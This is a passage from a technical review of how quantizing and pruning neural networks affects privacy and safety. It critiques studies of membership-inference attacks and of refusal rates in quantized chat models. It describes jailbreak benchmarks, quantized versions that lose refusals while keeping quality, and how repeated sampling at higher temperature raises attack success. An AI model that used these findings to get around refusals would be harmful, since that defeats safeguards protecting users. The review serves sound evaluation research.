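Fu and colleagues ran eight attacks, six black-box and two white-box, on networks compressed with six quantization methods. Three methods round a trained network (PyTorch's quantizer, AdaRound and QDrop) and three quantize during training (HAWQ, PACT and BSQ). They rounded both weights and activations to 2, 4, 6 or 8 bits. They used two sets of small photographs (CIFAR-100 and CINIC-10), a set of location check-ins and a set of Texas hospital records, and averaged each result over five trials.

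The table shows 4-bit results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. "Found" is the share of members identified at a 1% false-positive rate. WB-P is a white-box attack that uses the network's confidence in the correct label and the size of one of its gradients.

| Version | RMIA accuracy | RMIA found | WB-P accuracy | WB-P found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.1% | 51.8% | 89.0% | 82.4% |
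| PyTorch | 82.5% | 42.6% | 84.3% | 69.2% |
| AdaRound | 82.6% | 44.3% | 83.9% | 70.1% |
| QDrop | 81.4% | 46.8% | 85.7% | 71.3% |
| HAWQ | 87.0% | 50.1% | 88.5% | 81.2% |
| PACT | 86.0% | 50.7% | 88.3% | 80.7% |
| BSQ | 70.2% | 18.4% | 78.5% | 35.3% |

HAWQ and PACT barely changed the leakage. The three methods that round a finished network reduced it somewhat, but RMIA still identified more than 40% of members. BSQ gave much more protection, although the white-box attack found almost twice as many members of the BSQ network's training set as RMIA did. An evaluator who tested that network only through an API would underestimate what a phone owner could learn. Duddu and colleagues left white-box attacks out of their study because having the weights doesn't necessarily help the attacker, but it did help here.

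Fu and colleagues report accuracy in the main text and results at low false-positive rates in an appendix, where they say the trends are similar. This is broadly true for ResNet-18 but not for every network. On CINIC-10, PyTorch's quantizer reduced RMIA's accuracy against the MobileNetV2 network from 77.8% to 53.4%, removing 88% of the attack's advantage over guessing. But at a 1% false-positive rate, the attack still found 4.4% of members, down from 7.8%.

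The check-in data show the opposite pattern. PyTorch's quantizer left RMIA's accuracy almost unchanged (74.3% before and 74.4% after), but the share of members found fell from 17.5% to 12.0%. This fall is less certain than it looks because the test set has only 1,002 records, so about ten false alarms determine the threshold, and the appendix gives no standard deviations.

Fu and colleagues tested other bit-widths on the CIFAR-100 network. Quantizing to 8 bits had almost no effect on the attacks, while quantizing to 2 bits reduced the success of most of them to nearly that of guessing. But the 2-bit networks had often stopped working. With QDrop and HAWQ, accuracy on the training data fell to about 1%, which is what random answers would score with 100 categories. Such a network reveals little about its training data because it has lost most of what it learned.

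Fu and colleagues attribute the differences in privacy between networks to the networks' outputs. At 4 bits, ResNet-18 still gave members and non-members clearly different levels of confidence, whereas MobileNetV2's confidence levels for the two groups moved much closer together. They say that this "fully" explains the effect on privacy, which is too strong for a comparison of two networks. A black-box attacker sees only the outputs, so any change in the attack's success has to show up there. It would be more useful to know why the same bit-width affected the two networks so differently.

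### The attacker's shadow models and the network's training

Fu and colleagues don't say whether they quantized the shadow models. If they didn't, the attacker derived a rule for recognizing training examples from full-precision networks and applied it to a quantized one, whose confidence may follow a different pattern. The attack would then lose accuracy even if the quantized network leaked as much as a full-precision one.

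The ML-Leaks attack was right only 46.5% of the time against the BSQ version of ResNet-18, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, which suggests that this kind of mismatch occurred. Reversing every answer would have been more accurate, so the rule learned from the shadow models evidently didn't suit this network. Measuring at a fixed false-positive rate corrects a badly placed threshold, but it doesn't help if the attack has learned the wrong pattern.

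Yuan and Zhang (2022), in *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Neural Network Pruning*, show how much accuracy an attack can lose when the shadow models are pruned differently from the target. They normally pruned both in the same way. In a separate test, they randomly chose the pruning method and the share of weights to remove for each model, repeating this 20 times for every combination of network and dataset. The attack lost less than 1% of its accuracy on pictures of house numbers, but 26.8% on one network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten categories. A real attacker may not know how the developer compressed the network, but an evaluator measuring leakage should assume that the attacker does, as in the adaptive attacks on image classifiers.

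It is also unclear whether the networks quantized during training came from the same training run as the original. This matters most for BSQ, which adds a penalty to the training objective to push the network towards fewer bits. The penalty may itself reduce memorization, so BSQ's low leakage could come from the rounding, the penalty, or a different training run. To separate these, Fu and colleagues could have trained a full-precision network for the same time, with as much of BSQ's training recipe as full precision allows.

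### Comparing leakage at similar utility

Evaluators should compare the training-data leakage of networks that are about equally useful, or at least report leakage and usefulness together. Otherwise, they can mistake damage to a network for a gain in privacy. For example, a useless network that gives every input the same answer leaks nothing about its training data.

Fu and colleagues measure utility as accuracy on the training data, which is a poor choice for a study of memorization. A network can score 100% by memorizing its training records, and a lower score may mean only that it has memorized less. Users care about accuracy on new data. For the two networks they examined most closely, Fu and colleagues report enough to work out that accuracy, but readers must subtract the overfitting gap in one chart from the training accuracy in another.

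Duddu and colleagues report both test accuracy and attack accuracy. They tested an extreme form of quantization in which nearly every weight and activation is −1 or +1, then used distillation to recover some of the lost accuracy. The table shows CIFAR-10 results for AlexNet, an older image classifier, and SqueezeNet, a small uncompressed network. The attack uses a single confidence threshold.

| Network | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy |
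|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, original | 80.34% | 60.40% |
| AlexNet, binary | 66.80% | 51.40% |
| AlexNet, binary, distilled from the original | 73.50% | 51.85% |
| AlexNet, binary, distilled from a more accurate network | 76.23% | 53.51% |
| SqueezeNet | 81.92% | 53.07% |

Binary AlexNet leaked little about its training data, but it also lost 13.5 points of test accuracy. As distillation restored its accuracy, some of the leakage returned, although attack accuracy stayed well below the original's 60.4%. On another dataset, one binary network kept almost all of its test accuracy (89.60%, compared with 89.88% for the original) and leaked almost as much as the original (attack accuracy of 54.30%, compared with 54.86%).

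Without any quantization, SqueezeNet was slightly more accurate than the original AlexNet and leaked much less. Comparing a compressed network with its original shows what compression changed, but the original may not be the best alternative for a developer who needs a small, private network. A small network trained from scratch is therefore also a relevant baseline.

### Pruning and retraining

Duddu and colleagues also measured leakage before and after retraining pruned networks. They pruned networks trained on pictures of clothing, location check-ins and shopping records by setting weights near zero to exactly zero. Pruning alone reduced both attack accuracy and the networks' own accuracy on training and test data. Retraining then raised attack accuracy well above its level on the original networks, except after aggressive pruning, from which the networks could no longer recover.

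One suggested explanation for the greater leakage from pruned networks is that pruning forces a network to store the same information in fewer weights. But in the study that suggested this, SqueezeNet (5 MB) leaked less than AlexNet (240 MB), so having fewer weights does not by itself increase leakage. A simpler explanation is that the retrained networks had more passes over the training records than the original did.

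Yuan and Zhang studied 255 pruned networks, covering seven datasets, four network designs and four pruning methods. They removed between 50% and 90% of the weights and then retrained each network on the original training data. They found that most pruning methods increased leakage at similar test accuracy. Removing individual small weights caused more leakage than one of the methods that remove whole filters.

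The paper that introduced the SAMIA attack argues that pruning and retraining widen two gaps between members and non-members of the training set, one in confidence and one in sensitivity. It measured sensitivity by adding slight random noise to an input ten times and recording how much the output changed. SAMIA uses both gaps along with the correct label, so that it can learn different rules for different categories.

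The main charts compare SAMIA's accuracy against the pruned networks with a simpler confidence attack's accuracy against the originals, so part of the extra leakage measured in pruned networks could come from the stronger attack rather than from pruning. The stronger attack is unlikely to explain all of it, because Yuan and Zhang report that SAMIA performed about as well as older attacks when pruning removed only half of the weights, and the pruned networks still leaked consistently more than the originals at such low levels of pruning. Other charts show the simpler attack on both kinds of network, which is the fairer comparison. Each experiment ran only once, however, so small differences may be chance.

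The evidence on pruning is mixed. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) report in *Against Membership Inference Attack* that their pruning algorithm reduced attack accuracy by up to 13.6% compared with the baseline, while keeping the network's accuracy competitive. That figure is the best case, but the result is a reason not to assume that all pruning affects privacy in the same way.

### The equal-retraining control

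Neither Duddu and colleagues nor Yuan and Zhang gave an unpruned network the same extra training, so we can't tell how much of the added leakage comes from pruning and how much from training on the same records again. In the invented results below, the pruned network retrains for 50 epochs (passes through the training data).

| Network | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 86% | 60% |
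| Original, trained for 50 more epochs | 86% | 66% |
| Pruned, not retrained | 70% | 55% |
| Pruned, retrained for 50 epochs | 86% | 67% |

The second row shows that extra training alone raised attack accuracy against the original model by 6 points, which leaves 1 point of the 7-point rise for pruning. Reporting only the first and last rows would make pruning appear responsible for all 7 points. If attack accuracy in the second row had stayed at 60%, extra training alone could not explain the rise, and the explanation based on fewer weights would look much stronger.

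The same stopping rule can give the pruned network and the original different amounts of extra training. Yuan and Zhang stopped training each network once its validation error had failed to improve for five epochs. An original that has already met this rule might stop again almost immediately, while a damaged pruned network trains for much longer. The evaluator should record how many epochs the pruned network used and train the original for the same number, with the same records and learning rate. Repeating both runs from several starting points would show how much of any difference is due to chance.

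A developer who only needs to know whether the pruned network is safe to release can compare it directly with the original, because leakage exposes people in the training data whatever its cause. Controlling for the extra training matters when the developer wants to reduce the leakage. If the extra training causes it, switching pruning methods may achieve little, and changing the retraining is more promising.

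Yuan and Zhang's own defence works this way, penalizing the network during retraining for producing differently shaped sets of probabilities for different records. In most settings this brought attack accuracy down to around 50%, though it was less effective when the attacker trained shadow models with the same penalty. Because the penalty applies only during retraining, the result suggests that this stage strongly influences leakage. The penalty may also be hiding differences in confidence without removing what the network has memorized, so it doesn't replace the control.

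### Attackers who have both versions

All of these studies attack one network at a time, but some attackers would have access to both of the hypothetical company's models, the original through the API and the compressed version on the phone. *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks* (2026) describes the CompLeak study, which found that combining information from the original and compressed models can make membership inference more effective. An evaluator who tests each model separately could therefore find that the phone model leaks no more than the API model, but miss an increase in risk from releasing both. To measure that increase, the evaluator would compare an attacker who has only the original with one who has both versions.

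*On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks* also points out that membership inference doesn't measure whether an attacker can recover sensitive content. A low score on these tests is therefore little evidence that an attacker couldn't reconstruct a face or a document from the network.

### Ranking quantization methods without an attack

Any attack can miss leakage that a better one would find. Aubinais and colleagues avoid running attacks and instead use a theoretical indicator to rank methods of quantizing a trained model.

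Their argument starts from the limited number of forms a quantized model can take, since each weight has only a few possible values. One form has the lowest average loss, or error, on the population from which the training records came. If that form is clearly better than the others, almost any training set will lead to it, so the chosen form reveals little about individual records. If several forms are nearly tied, a few records can decide which one is chosen, and an attacker can learn something about those records from the result.

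The indicator, r, measures how clear the winner is:

r = ½ × the smallest value, over all rivals, of (gap² / variance)

The gap is the rival's average loss minus the winner's. The variance measures how much the difference between their losses varies from record to record. If a rival's average loss is 0.02 higher than the winner's, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.2, the formula gives ½ × 0.0004/0.04, or 0.005. Doubling the gap quadruples this to 0.02. A higher value means more privacy. In theory, for a large number of training records, n, the advantage of even the best possible attack shrinks at least about as fast as e^(−nr).

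Because nobody can check every possible form of a large network, Aubinais and colleagues save copies of the model at several points during training, quantize each copy and compare the losses. On artificial data, they compared the resulting rankings with those from a classifier trained to detect whether data had been used in training. The average rank correlation was 0.86, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Their method's ranking settled after about 15 training runs, while the classifier needed around 150.

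The ranking also matched the results of attacks on a small language model that the researchers had trained further on descriptions of molecules. The quantized versions that ranked as most private on the indicator were the hardest to attack with the form of the 2022 per-example attack that needs less computation. In tests on predicting the properties of molecules, quantizing to 2 bits or more preserved accuracy but did not improve privacy. Restricting each weight to −1, 0 or +1 improved privacy but reduced performance by about 10%.

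An engineer choosing between several ways to quantize the same model could use the indicator to decide which quantized versions to attack first. It can't show whether quantization made the model more or less private than the original, because the formula only compares quantized versions with each other. Aubinais and colleagues had to use attacks to compare quantized models with the original. The indicator also doesn't cover pruning, and it gives one number for a whole quantization method, so it can't identify the people whose data is most exposed.

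The theory also assumes that the chosen form has the lowest training loss of all possible quantized forms. Rounding a finished network doesn't ensure this, since a different combination of rounded weights might fit the training data better. The experiments suggest that the ranking is still useful when the assumption fails, but the indicator doesn't guarantee privacy for a particular file.

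## Refusal of harmful requests after quantization

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. Evaluators usually test this by sending a model a fixed list of such requests and counting its refusals. Two preprints from June 2026 report such tests on quantized models and reach different conclusions. Kadadekar found nine quantized versions whose writing quality held up while their refusal rates fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, found that for seven of nine models, attacks succeeded no more often on the 4-bit versions than on the originals.

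A developer who read only Kadadekar would test the refusals of every quantized version before release, while one who read only Prasad and Pal might reasonably assume that 4-bit quantization is safe for a model that already refuses well. The studies used different models, quantized files, prompts, scoring and serving software, so they may conflict less than they seem to.

### Kadadekar's test of 51 versions

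Kadadekar tested 51 versions of six models with between 1.2 and 7.6 billion weights. Forty are in GGUF format and range from 16 bits per weight down to about 2, and the other 11 are 4-bit AWQ or GPTQ versions. Each version answered 735 quality questions and 468 safety questions. The safety questions came from AdvBench (harmful requests), a set of jailbreak prompts (harmful requests worded to get around refusals), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common falsehoods) and BBQ (questions that test for social bias).

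Kadadekar called a version "hidden-danger" if, compared with its 16-bit baseline, its quality fell by no more than 2 percentage points and its refusal rate fell by at least 10 points. A developer who checked only quality would probably approve such a version. Nine versions met this definition, including seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions. The quality column in the table uses BERTScore, which measures how closely an answer resembles a reference answer.

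| Model and format | Change in quality (points) | Change in refusal (points) | Net refusals lost out of 220 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, AWQ | +8.27 | −61.82 | 136 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 | 150 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, GGUF Q3_K_S | +0.98 | −13.64 | 30 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, AWQ | −0.83 | −22.73 | 50 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, GPTQ | 0.00 | −20.91 | 46 |
| Mistral 7B, AWQ | −1.46 | −15.91 | 35 |
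| Mistral 7B, GPTQ | −0.26 | −12.27 | 27 |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 | 122 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GGUF Q2_K | +2.39 | −12.27 | 27 |

The last column is calculated from the published percentages. Every change in refusal is a whole multiple of 1/220, and no smaller number of prompts would produce all of them, so the refusal rate must cover 220 of the 468 safety questions. These are probably 100 AdvBench requests and 120 jailbreak prompts, since Kadadekar elsewhere mentions 100 prompts per version. If so, the rate combines direct requests with attempts to get around the safeguards, and a fall could come from either group.

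With 220 prompts and 20% disagreement, a paired test can reliably detect a change of about 8 points, so most of these results are unlikely to be due to chance. Kadadekar's method of counting refusals and choice of baseline are more serious concerns.

### Counting refusals by their wording

Kadadekar describes a language model, gemma3:12b, as the primary judge of the safety answers. But the figures in the list of hidden-danger versions must come from a different scorer, because they include falls of 55.45 and 68.18 points for GPTQ versions, while the largest change in any GPTQ version under gemma3:12b's scoring was 51.36 points. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026), from the research programme behind the preprint, describes a scorer that searches each reply for about 15 text patterns typical of refusals.

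A pattern search misses refusals whose wording doesn't match its patterns. If the original model nearly always opens with the same apology and the quantized one declines in several different ways, the search will show a fall in refusals even if both models decline every request. Kadadekar found that versions with larger falls in refusal also tended to lose their standard opening, vary their openings more and write longer refusals. Some of the measured fall may therefore reflect a change in phrasing.

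The same programme has found this problem in its own data. For Banterhearts' *Conclusive Report 138-143* (2026), a reviewer read 63 cases in which a model seemed to switch between refusing and complying when the server processed a different number of requests at once. Only 17 were real changes in behaviour, and the other 46 (73%) were artifacts of the pattern search. The check had only one reviewer and didn't test quantization, so the 73% doesn't carry over to Kadadekar's results, but the errors it found are a good reason to read the replies.

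The judge's results support some of the hidden-danger findings better than others. Llama 3.2 1B in the Q3_K_S format lost 13.64 points by the pattern search, but the judge found no change larger than 8.18 points in any Q3_K_S version, which would put this one below the 10-point threshold. That is hard to reconcile with Kadadekar's statement that every hidden-danger version kept its classification when a second judge relabelled the answers.

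The Mistral results are also uncertain. On one 4-bit GGUF version of Mistral 7B, the refusal rates from the pattern search and the judge differed by 65.45 points. The AWQ and GPTQ versions of the same model are on the list for falls of only 15.91 and 12.27 points. The evidence is firmer for the biggest falls, because the judge also measured changes of 56.82 points in an AWQ version and 51.36 in a GPTQ version.

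Kadadekar proposes an easily computed screening score based on changes in the wording of refusals. It flagged all nine hidden-danger versions and one borderline case, and put 23 of the 45 quantized versions in a low-risk group. Kadadekar warns that the score was tuned on these same versions and needs recalibrating before use elsewhere. Changes in wording also cause the pattern search to miss refusals, so the score may partly be predicting the search's mistakes.

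### Whether the baseline differed only in precision

Where no 16-bit run was available, Kadadekar used the highest available precision as the baseline. The results include six models but only four comparisons for Q8_0, the 8-bit GGUF format, possibly because Q8_0 was the baseline for the other two, although their Q8_0 runs may instead be missing. The Q8_0 versions that were compared with a baseline differed from it by at most 2.60 points by the judge's measure, so using Q8_0 as the baseline probably matters little for a fall of 60 points. It could matter for the two falls of 12.27 points, which are only 2.27 points past the threshold.

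The serving software is a bigger problem. Kadadekar ran the GGUF versions through Ollama, a program built on llama.cpp, and used the AutoAWQ and AutoGPTQ libraries for the other 11. Kadadekar's model card *Self-Quantized Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct* (2026) lists a Hugging Face text-generation function as the evaluation software for one GPTQ version. If the 16-bit baselines ran in Ollama with the rest of the GGUF series, the AWQ and GPTQ versions differ from them in software as well as precision.

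Different software can also use a different chat template, the text that marks where the user's message starts and ends and may add standing instructions. Ollama normally applies a template automatically, while a script that calls a model directly has to apply one itself. A model that learned to refuse with one template may refuse less often with another or with none. Kadadekar doesn't report whether the templates matched, but Chimeraforge's *Conclusive Report 134-137*, from the same programme, lists template differences between serving programs among its findings.

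Two patterns in the results suggest that something other than rounding changed. First, the AWQ and GPTQ versions of Llama 3.2 1B both scored more than 8 points higher on quality than the baseline. Rounding seldom improves a model that much, and two different methods would be unlikely to improve it by almost the same amount. Second, the judge found a change of at most 2.73 points in the 4-bit GGUF versions (Q4_K_M) of all six models, which ran in the same software as the rest of the GGUF series. Q4_K_M may just preserve refusals better than AWQ and GPTQ do, but these results can't separate the effect of the format from that of the software.

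For a separate analysis of the models' internal activity, Kadadekar loaded 17 versions through Hugging Face: the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions and the six 16-bit originals. Sending the 220 refusal prompts to those originals, with the same template, would have provided the necessary control by showing how much of each fall came from quantization.

### Prasad and Pal's test of precision and temperature

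Prasad and Pal tested nine chat models from six families at three precisions: the 16-bit original, an 8-bit GPTQ version and a 4-bit AWQ version. They ran each version at six sampling temperatures from 0 to 1. Combining every model, precision and temperature would give 162 configurations. They report 161, with 2,000 responses each, or about 322,000 in total. An ensemble of six models judged the responses, and the main metric was the attack success rate.

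Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token. If the model gives token i a score zᵢ, the probability of choosing it at temperature T is proportional to exp(zᵢ/T). Suppose the model is choosing between a token that begins a refusal and one that begins a compliant answer, and the refusal token scores 2 points higher. The model picks the compliant token 11.9% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 1.8% at 0.5. At a temperature of 0, called greedy decoding, it always picks the highest-scoring token.

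After 4-bit quantization, attack success stayed the same or fell in seven of the nine models. The clearest harm was to SmolLM3-3B, which already had the weakest safeguards. Attack success against it rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Prasad and Pal conclude that ordinary 4-bit and 8-bit quantization can be reasonable for models with strong safeguards, and that temperature is the larger risk.

Their reason is that higher temperatures made some models inconsistent. They measure this with a rate called DFR, which reached 53.0% at a temperature of 1 even though average attack success often changed only modestly. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, defines a decision flip as a model refusing a prompt in some runs and complying in others, and DFR is presumably a similar rate. Larsen tested 876 harmful prompts on four models at four temperatures with five random seeds, and found flips on 18% to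 28% of prompts. For Llama 3.1 8B, the flip rate rose from 5.1% at a temperature of 0 to 23.6% at 1.

Average attack success can conceal such flips. Imagine one model that has a 10% chance of giving a harmful answer every time it receives any prompt, and another that always answers the same 10% of prompts and always refuses the rest. Both have an attack success rate of 10%. If the evaluator samples k answers to a prompt, and p is the chance that each is harmful, the chance of a mixed set of answers is

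1 − pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ

With five samples, the first model flips on 41% of prompts and the second on none. An attacker who can try five times will get a harmful answer to 41% of prompts from the first model and 10% from the second. This difference matters for the hypothetical phone app, whose owner can retry as often as they like. Under the formula, the flip rate also rises with the number of samples, so rates from studies that sampled different numbers of answers aren't directly comparable.

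Prasad and Pal use a Compound Degradation Index to test whether quantization and temperature worsen each other's effects. Their results range from −0.195 to +0.045, which they describe as largely sub-additive, meaning the two changes together usually do less harm than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose attack success is 10% for the original model at temperature 0, 14% after quantization alone and 15% after raising the temperature alone. If the effects added up, both changes together would give 19%. A result of 17% would be sub-additive by 2 points, or −0.02 if the index uses the same scale as the attack success rate.

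A negative index doesn't mean the combination is safe. In this example, attack success is still higher with both changes than with either alone. The index can also be strongly negative when one change alone raises attack success almost to its maximum.

### When a weaker model looks safer

Refusal rate and attack success rate add up to 100% only if every reply is either a refusal or a harmful answer. Quantized models can also give replies that are neither, such as incoherent text or an attempt to comply that contains nothing useful. The figures in this table are invented.

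| Reply to a harmful request | Original | 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 80% | 60% |
| Harmful answer | 20% | 15% |
| Neither | 0% | 25% |

The refusal rate has fallen by 20 points, so the 4-bit version would be much less safe by Kadadekar's measure. The attack success rate has also fallen, by 5 points, so the same version would be safer by a measure like Prasad and Pal's. The two preprints could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model without either making an error. Kadadekar's quality threshold reduces this problem by excluding models that have obviously broken down, such as the AWQ and GPTQ versions of Qwen2.5 1.5B, which lost both quality and refusals. But a model could still write fluently while failing at the harder tasks in a harmful request.

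A compressed model can look safer because it has become less able to do harm, a problem known as the capability confound. This is particularly important for AgentHarm, a benchmark that measures how much a model completes of harmful tasks that involve several steps and software tools. If the original model refuses 40% of tasks and completes 80% of the others, its completion rate is 48%. If the compressed model refuses only 20% but completes 50% of the others, its completion rate is 40%, so it looks safer even though it refuses half as often.

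*Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested methods that shorten the reasoning a model writes before it answers, not quantization. Smaller models often scored near zero on AgentHarm because they couldn't finish the tasks, so their low scores didn't measure willingness to refuse. The paper therefore reports AgentHarm results only for models capable enough to do the tasks. Of the six base models tested, this left only Qwen3-8B and its compressed versions.

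Even with that precaution, the two safety benchmarks sometimes gave conflicting results. When Zeng and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to be concise, its share of safe responses on HarmBench fell from 68.8% to 63.0%, which looks less safe, but its completion rate on AgentHarm also fell, from 55.5% to 52.0%, which looks safer. The shorter reasoning may have made the model slightly worse at long tasks, or it may have affected the two kinds of request differently. Testing both versions on harmless tasks of similar difficulty would help distinguish these explanations.

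Randomness in sampling can have a similar effect. Larsen found the lowest rate of harmful compliance, 3.0%, at a temperature of 1, but suggests that the models' answers may have become too incoherent to be useful. The effect of temperature also depends on the model. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 always increased average harmfulness in models based on Llama, but had no discernible effect on those based on Mistral.

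If attacks succeed less often because compression has made the model less capable, the immediate harm may still be lower. But the lower success rate is poor evidence that compression preserved the model's refusals, and the benefit could disappear if an attacker supplies the missing steps. Evaluators can avoid much of this ambiguity by reporting refusals, harmful answers and other replies separately.

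### How reliable the judges are

Both preprints depend on language models to classify replies. To check gemma3:12b, Kadadekar had Claude Sonnet 4 relabel 11,470 answers. The two judges agreed on 89.9% of them, with a Cohen's κ of 0.873. This statistic adjusts for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Kadadekar's figures imply a chance agreement of about 20%, which is too low for a choice between two labels, such as refusal and compliance. Two judges who agree on 89.9% of answers must use each label about as often as each other, so they would agree by chance on roughly half the answers or more, and κ could not exceed about 0.80.

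Kadadekar probably calculated κ across all the safety tasks together, treating "refusal", "truthful", "unbiased" and their opposites as one list of labels. No judge would call an answer about social bias a refusal, so combining the tasks understates how often the judges would agree by chance, which inflates κ. The results for each task are more useful. The judges agreed on 91.1% of the AdvBench answers and 86.1% of the jailbreak answers, so with two labels κ could be at most about 0.82 and 0.73. It may be much lower. If both judges called 90% of the AdvBench answers refusals, κ for that task would be only about 0.51.

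Two judges can also agree and both be wrong, so evaluators need human labels as well. Zeng and colleagues compared human labels on 513 responses with those from Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. The two sets of labels matched for 90.25% of responses (κ = 0.795). Llama Guard missed 20 of the 195 responses that people called unsafe and flagged 30 of the 318 that people called safe, a false-alarm rate of 9.4%.

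That error rate can hide a large relative change when harmful answers are rare. Suppose compression doubles the true rate of harmful answers from 2% to 4%. A judge with Llama Guard's error rates would flag 11.0% of answers before compression and 12.6% after. The difference shrinks only from 2 percentage points to 1.6, but the doubling looks like an increase of about 15%.

This calculation assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of mistake on both models. If compression changes the style of the replies, it may also change the judge's error rate. A judge that wrongly flags 9% of the original's safe replies and 12% of the compressed model's would make the compressed model appear about 3 percentage points more harmful even if the two were equally safe. An ensemble like Prasad and Pal's should reduce mistakes that only one judge makes, but not those that all six share. Evaluators should therefore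 have people label a sample of replies from each model without telling them which model wrote each reply.

### Possible reasons for the disagreement

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, cites both preprints and investigates why such studies disagree. Kaya tested Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B at a temperature of 0, comparing each quantized version with a 16-bit original in the same software. Kaya included an 8-bit version to measure how much the results vary when quantization should have almost no effect. At 8 bits, the judge's label differed on 3% to 10% of prompts, but the overall rates hardly changed.

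At 4 bits, two of the models changed in opposite directions, on different tests. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of 400 jailbreak prompts from the WildJailbreak benchmark before quantization and 34.8% after. It also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests written in the same style, so better recognition of harm does not fully explain the drop. Qwen2.5-3B showed no significant change on the jailbreak prompts. In a different test, where the evaluator supplied the first few words of a compliant reply, Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content 6.2 percentage points more often after quantization, while Llama-3.2-3B did not change.

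The choice of prompts can therefore decide whether an evaluator finds a change at all, and so can the choice of labels. The rise for Qwen2.5-3B was 19.4 points with human labels (95% interval 6.0 to 33.4), larger than with the judge's labels. The judge tended to miss replies that had begun to comply when the 128-token limit cut them off. Kaya was the only human annotator, so the larger figure also needs confirmation.

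Kaya then tested whether the changes came from the particular rounding errors or from any disturbance of that size. If W is a weight and E its rounding error, the quantized model uses W + E. Kaya built models with the errors reversed (W − E), shuffled within small groups of weights, or replaced by random noise of the same size. Shuffled errors and random noise had little effect on average. Reversing the errors tended to move behaviour in the opposite direction, and halving or doubling them made the change correspondingly smaller or larger.

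This supports the view that two 4-bit files made from the same model can affect refusal differently. Results with other formats also varied. AWQ increased harmful continuations in Qwen2.5-3B by 4.8 points but did not significantly change Llama-3.2-3B, and llama.cpp's Q4_K_M did not significantly change either model. Differences between checkpoints are therefore a plausible reason for the conflict between the June preprints. The preprints also overlap less because Prasad and Pal used GPTQ only at 8 bits, so their study has no counterpart to Kadadekar's six 4-bit GPTQ versions, four of which were hidden-danger. Three of Kadadekar's five AWQ versions were also hidden-danger.

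The most direct comparison between Kadadekar and Kaya is on Llama 3.2 3B, which both tested. Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ versions refused harmful requests less often than the baseline, by 22.73 and 20.91 percentage points. Kaya's AWQ version complied about as often as the original, with an interval from 3.0 points less to 4.8 points more, and the GPTQ version complied 5.2 points less often. The prompts, quantized files, scoring and software all differed, so this doesn't prove that Kadadekar's result is wrong. But the model, its size, the name of the method and the 4-bit label can't explain the difference, because they were the same in both.

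Model size is generally a weak explanation for lost refusals. Kadadekar's largest falls in refusals were in models with 1.2 and 2.7 billion weights, but 4-bit GGUF versions of the same models hardly changed by the judge's count. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, also found lost refusals among 11 models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights. They quantized the stored results that a model reuses while writing, not its weights, and found no bit-width that was safe for every model. Mistral 7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%, which supports Kadadekar's broader point that a model can lose refusals even when its quality is preserved.

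Loss of general ability doesn't explain Kaya's results either. The format that most damaged the models' ability to predict text did not significantly change Qwen2.5-3B's behaviour in the test where it was otherwise vulnerable. With half of the normal rounding error, Llama-3.2-3B predicted text almost as well as before, but its rate of compliance with jailbreak prompts had already fallen by 5.8 points. A developer who checked only perplexity would probably have missed that change.

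Temperature is unlikely to be the main cause of the disagreement, because Prasad and Pal included a temperature of 0, the setting that Banterhearts reports for its own tests. Comparing Kadadekar's results with Prasad and Pal's temperature-0 results would remove the remaining doubt. Differences in prompts, scoring and quantized files could each explain part of the disagreement, as could the software in Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ comparisons. The two preprints alone don't give enough information to determine how much each contributed.

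Researchers could separate these causes by changing one element at a time. They could first run Kadadekar's Llama 3.2 1B files, which have the largest reported falls, and the 16-bit original in the same software at a temperature of 0. Kaya compared two serving programs by sending both identical token sequences, which rules out a difference in chat templates. If the fall of more than 60 points remained, researchers could then test the same files with Prasad and Pal's prompts and judges, and have people check a sample of the replies.

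## Broad trustworthiness benchmarks and the choice of baseline

A compressed chat model can refuse harmful requests as often as its original and still disclose more private information, or make worse predictions about women than about men. Broad trustworthiness benchmarks test many such behaviours. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan et al., 2024) is an early comparison of compressed models on one of these benchmarks.

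They compressed three language models, each with 13 billion weights (Llama 2, its chat version and Vicuna), using five methods. GPTQ and AWQ store the weights in 8, 4 or 3 bits. The other three methods set two weights in every group of four to zero. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, Wanda also considers the size of the inputs they multiply, and SparseGPT adjusts the remaining weights to compensate.

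The benchmark, DecodingTrust, scores models from 0 to 100 on eight dimensions: stereotypes, toxicity, privacy, fairness, ethics, and robustness to altered text, to unfamiliar inputs and to misleading examples in the prompt. Hong and colleagues also tested general knowledge with MMLU.

| Compression | Loss compared with the 13-billion-weight original |
|---|---|
| 8-bit quantization | Under 3 points on every measure |
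| 4-bit quantization (Llama 2 Chat) | Under 5 points on every dimension |
| Pruning half of the weights | Over 5 points on at least three dimensions |
| 3-bit AWQ (Llama 2 Chat) | About 10 points on fairness, its worst result |
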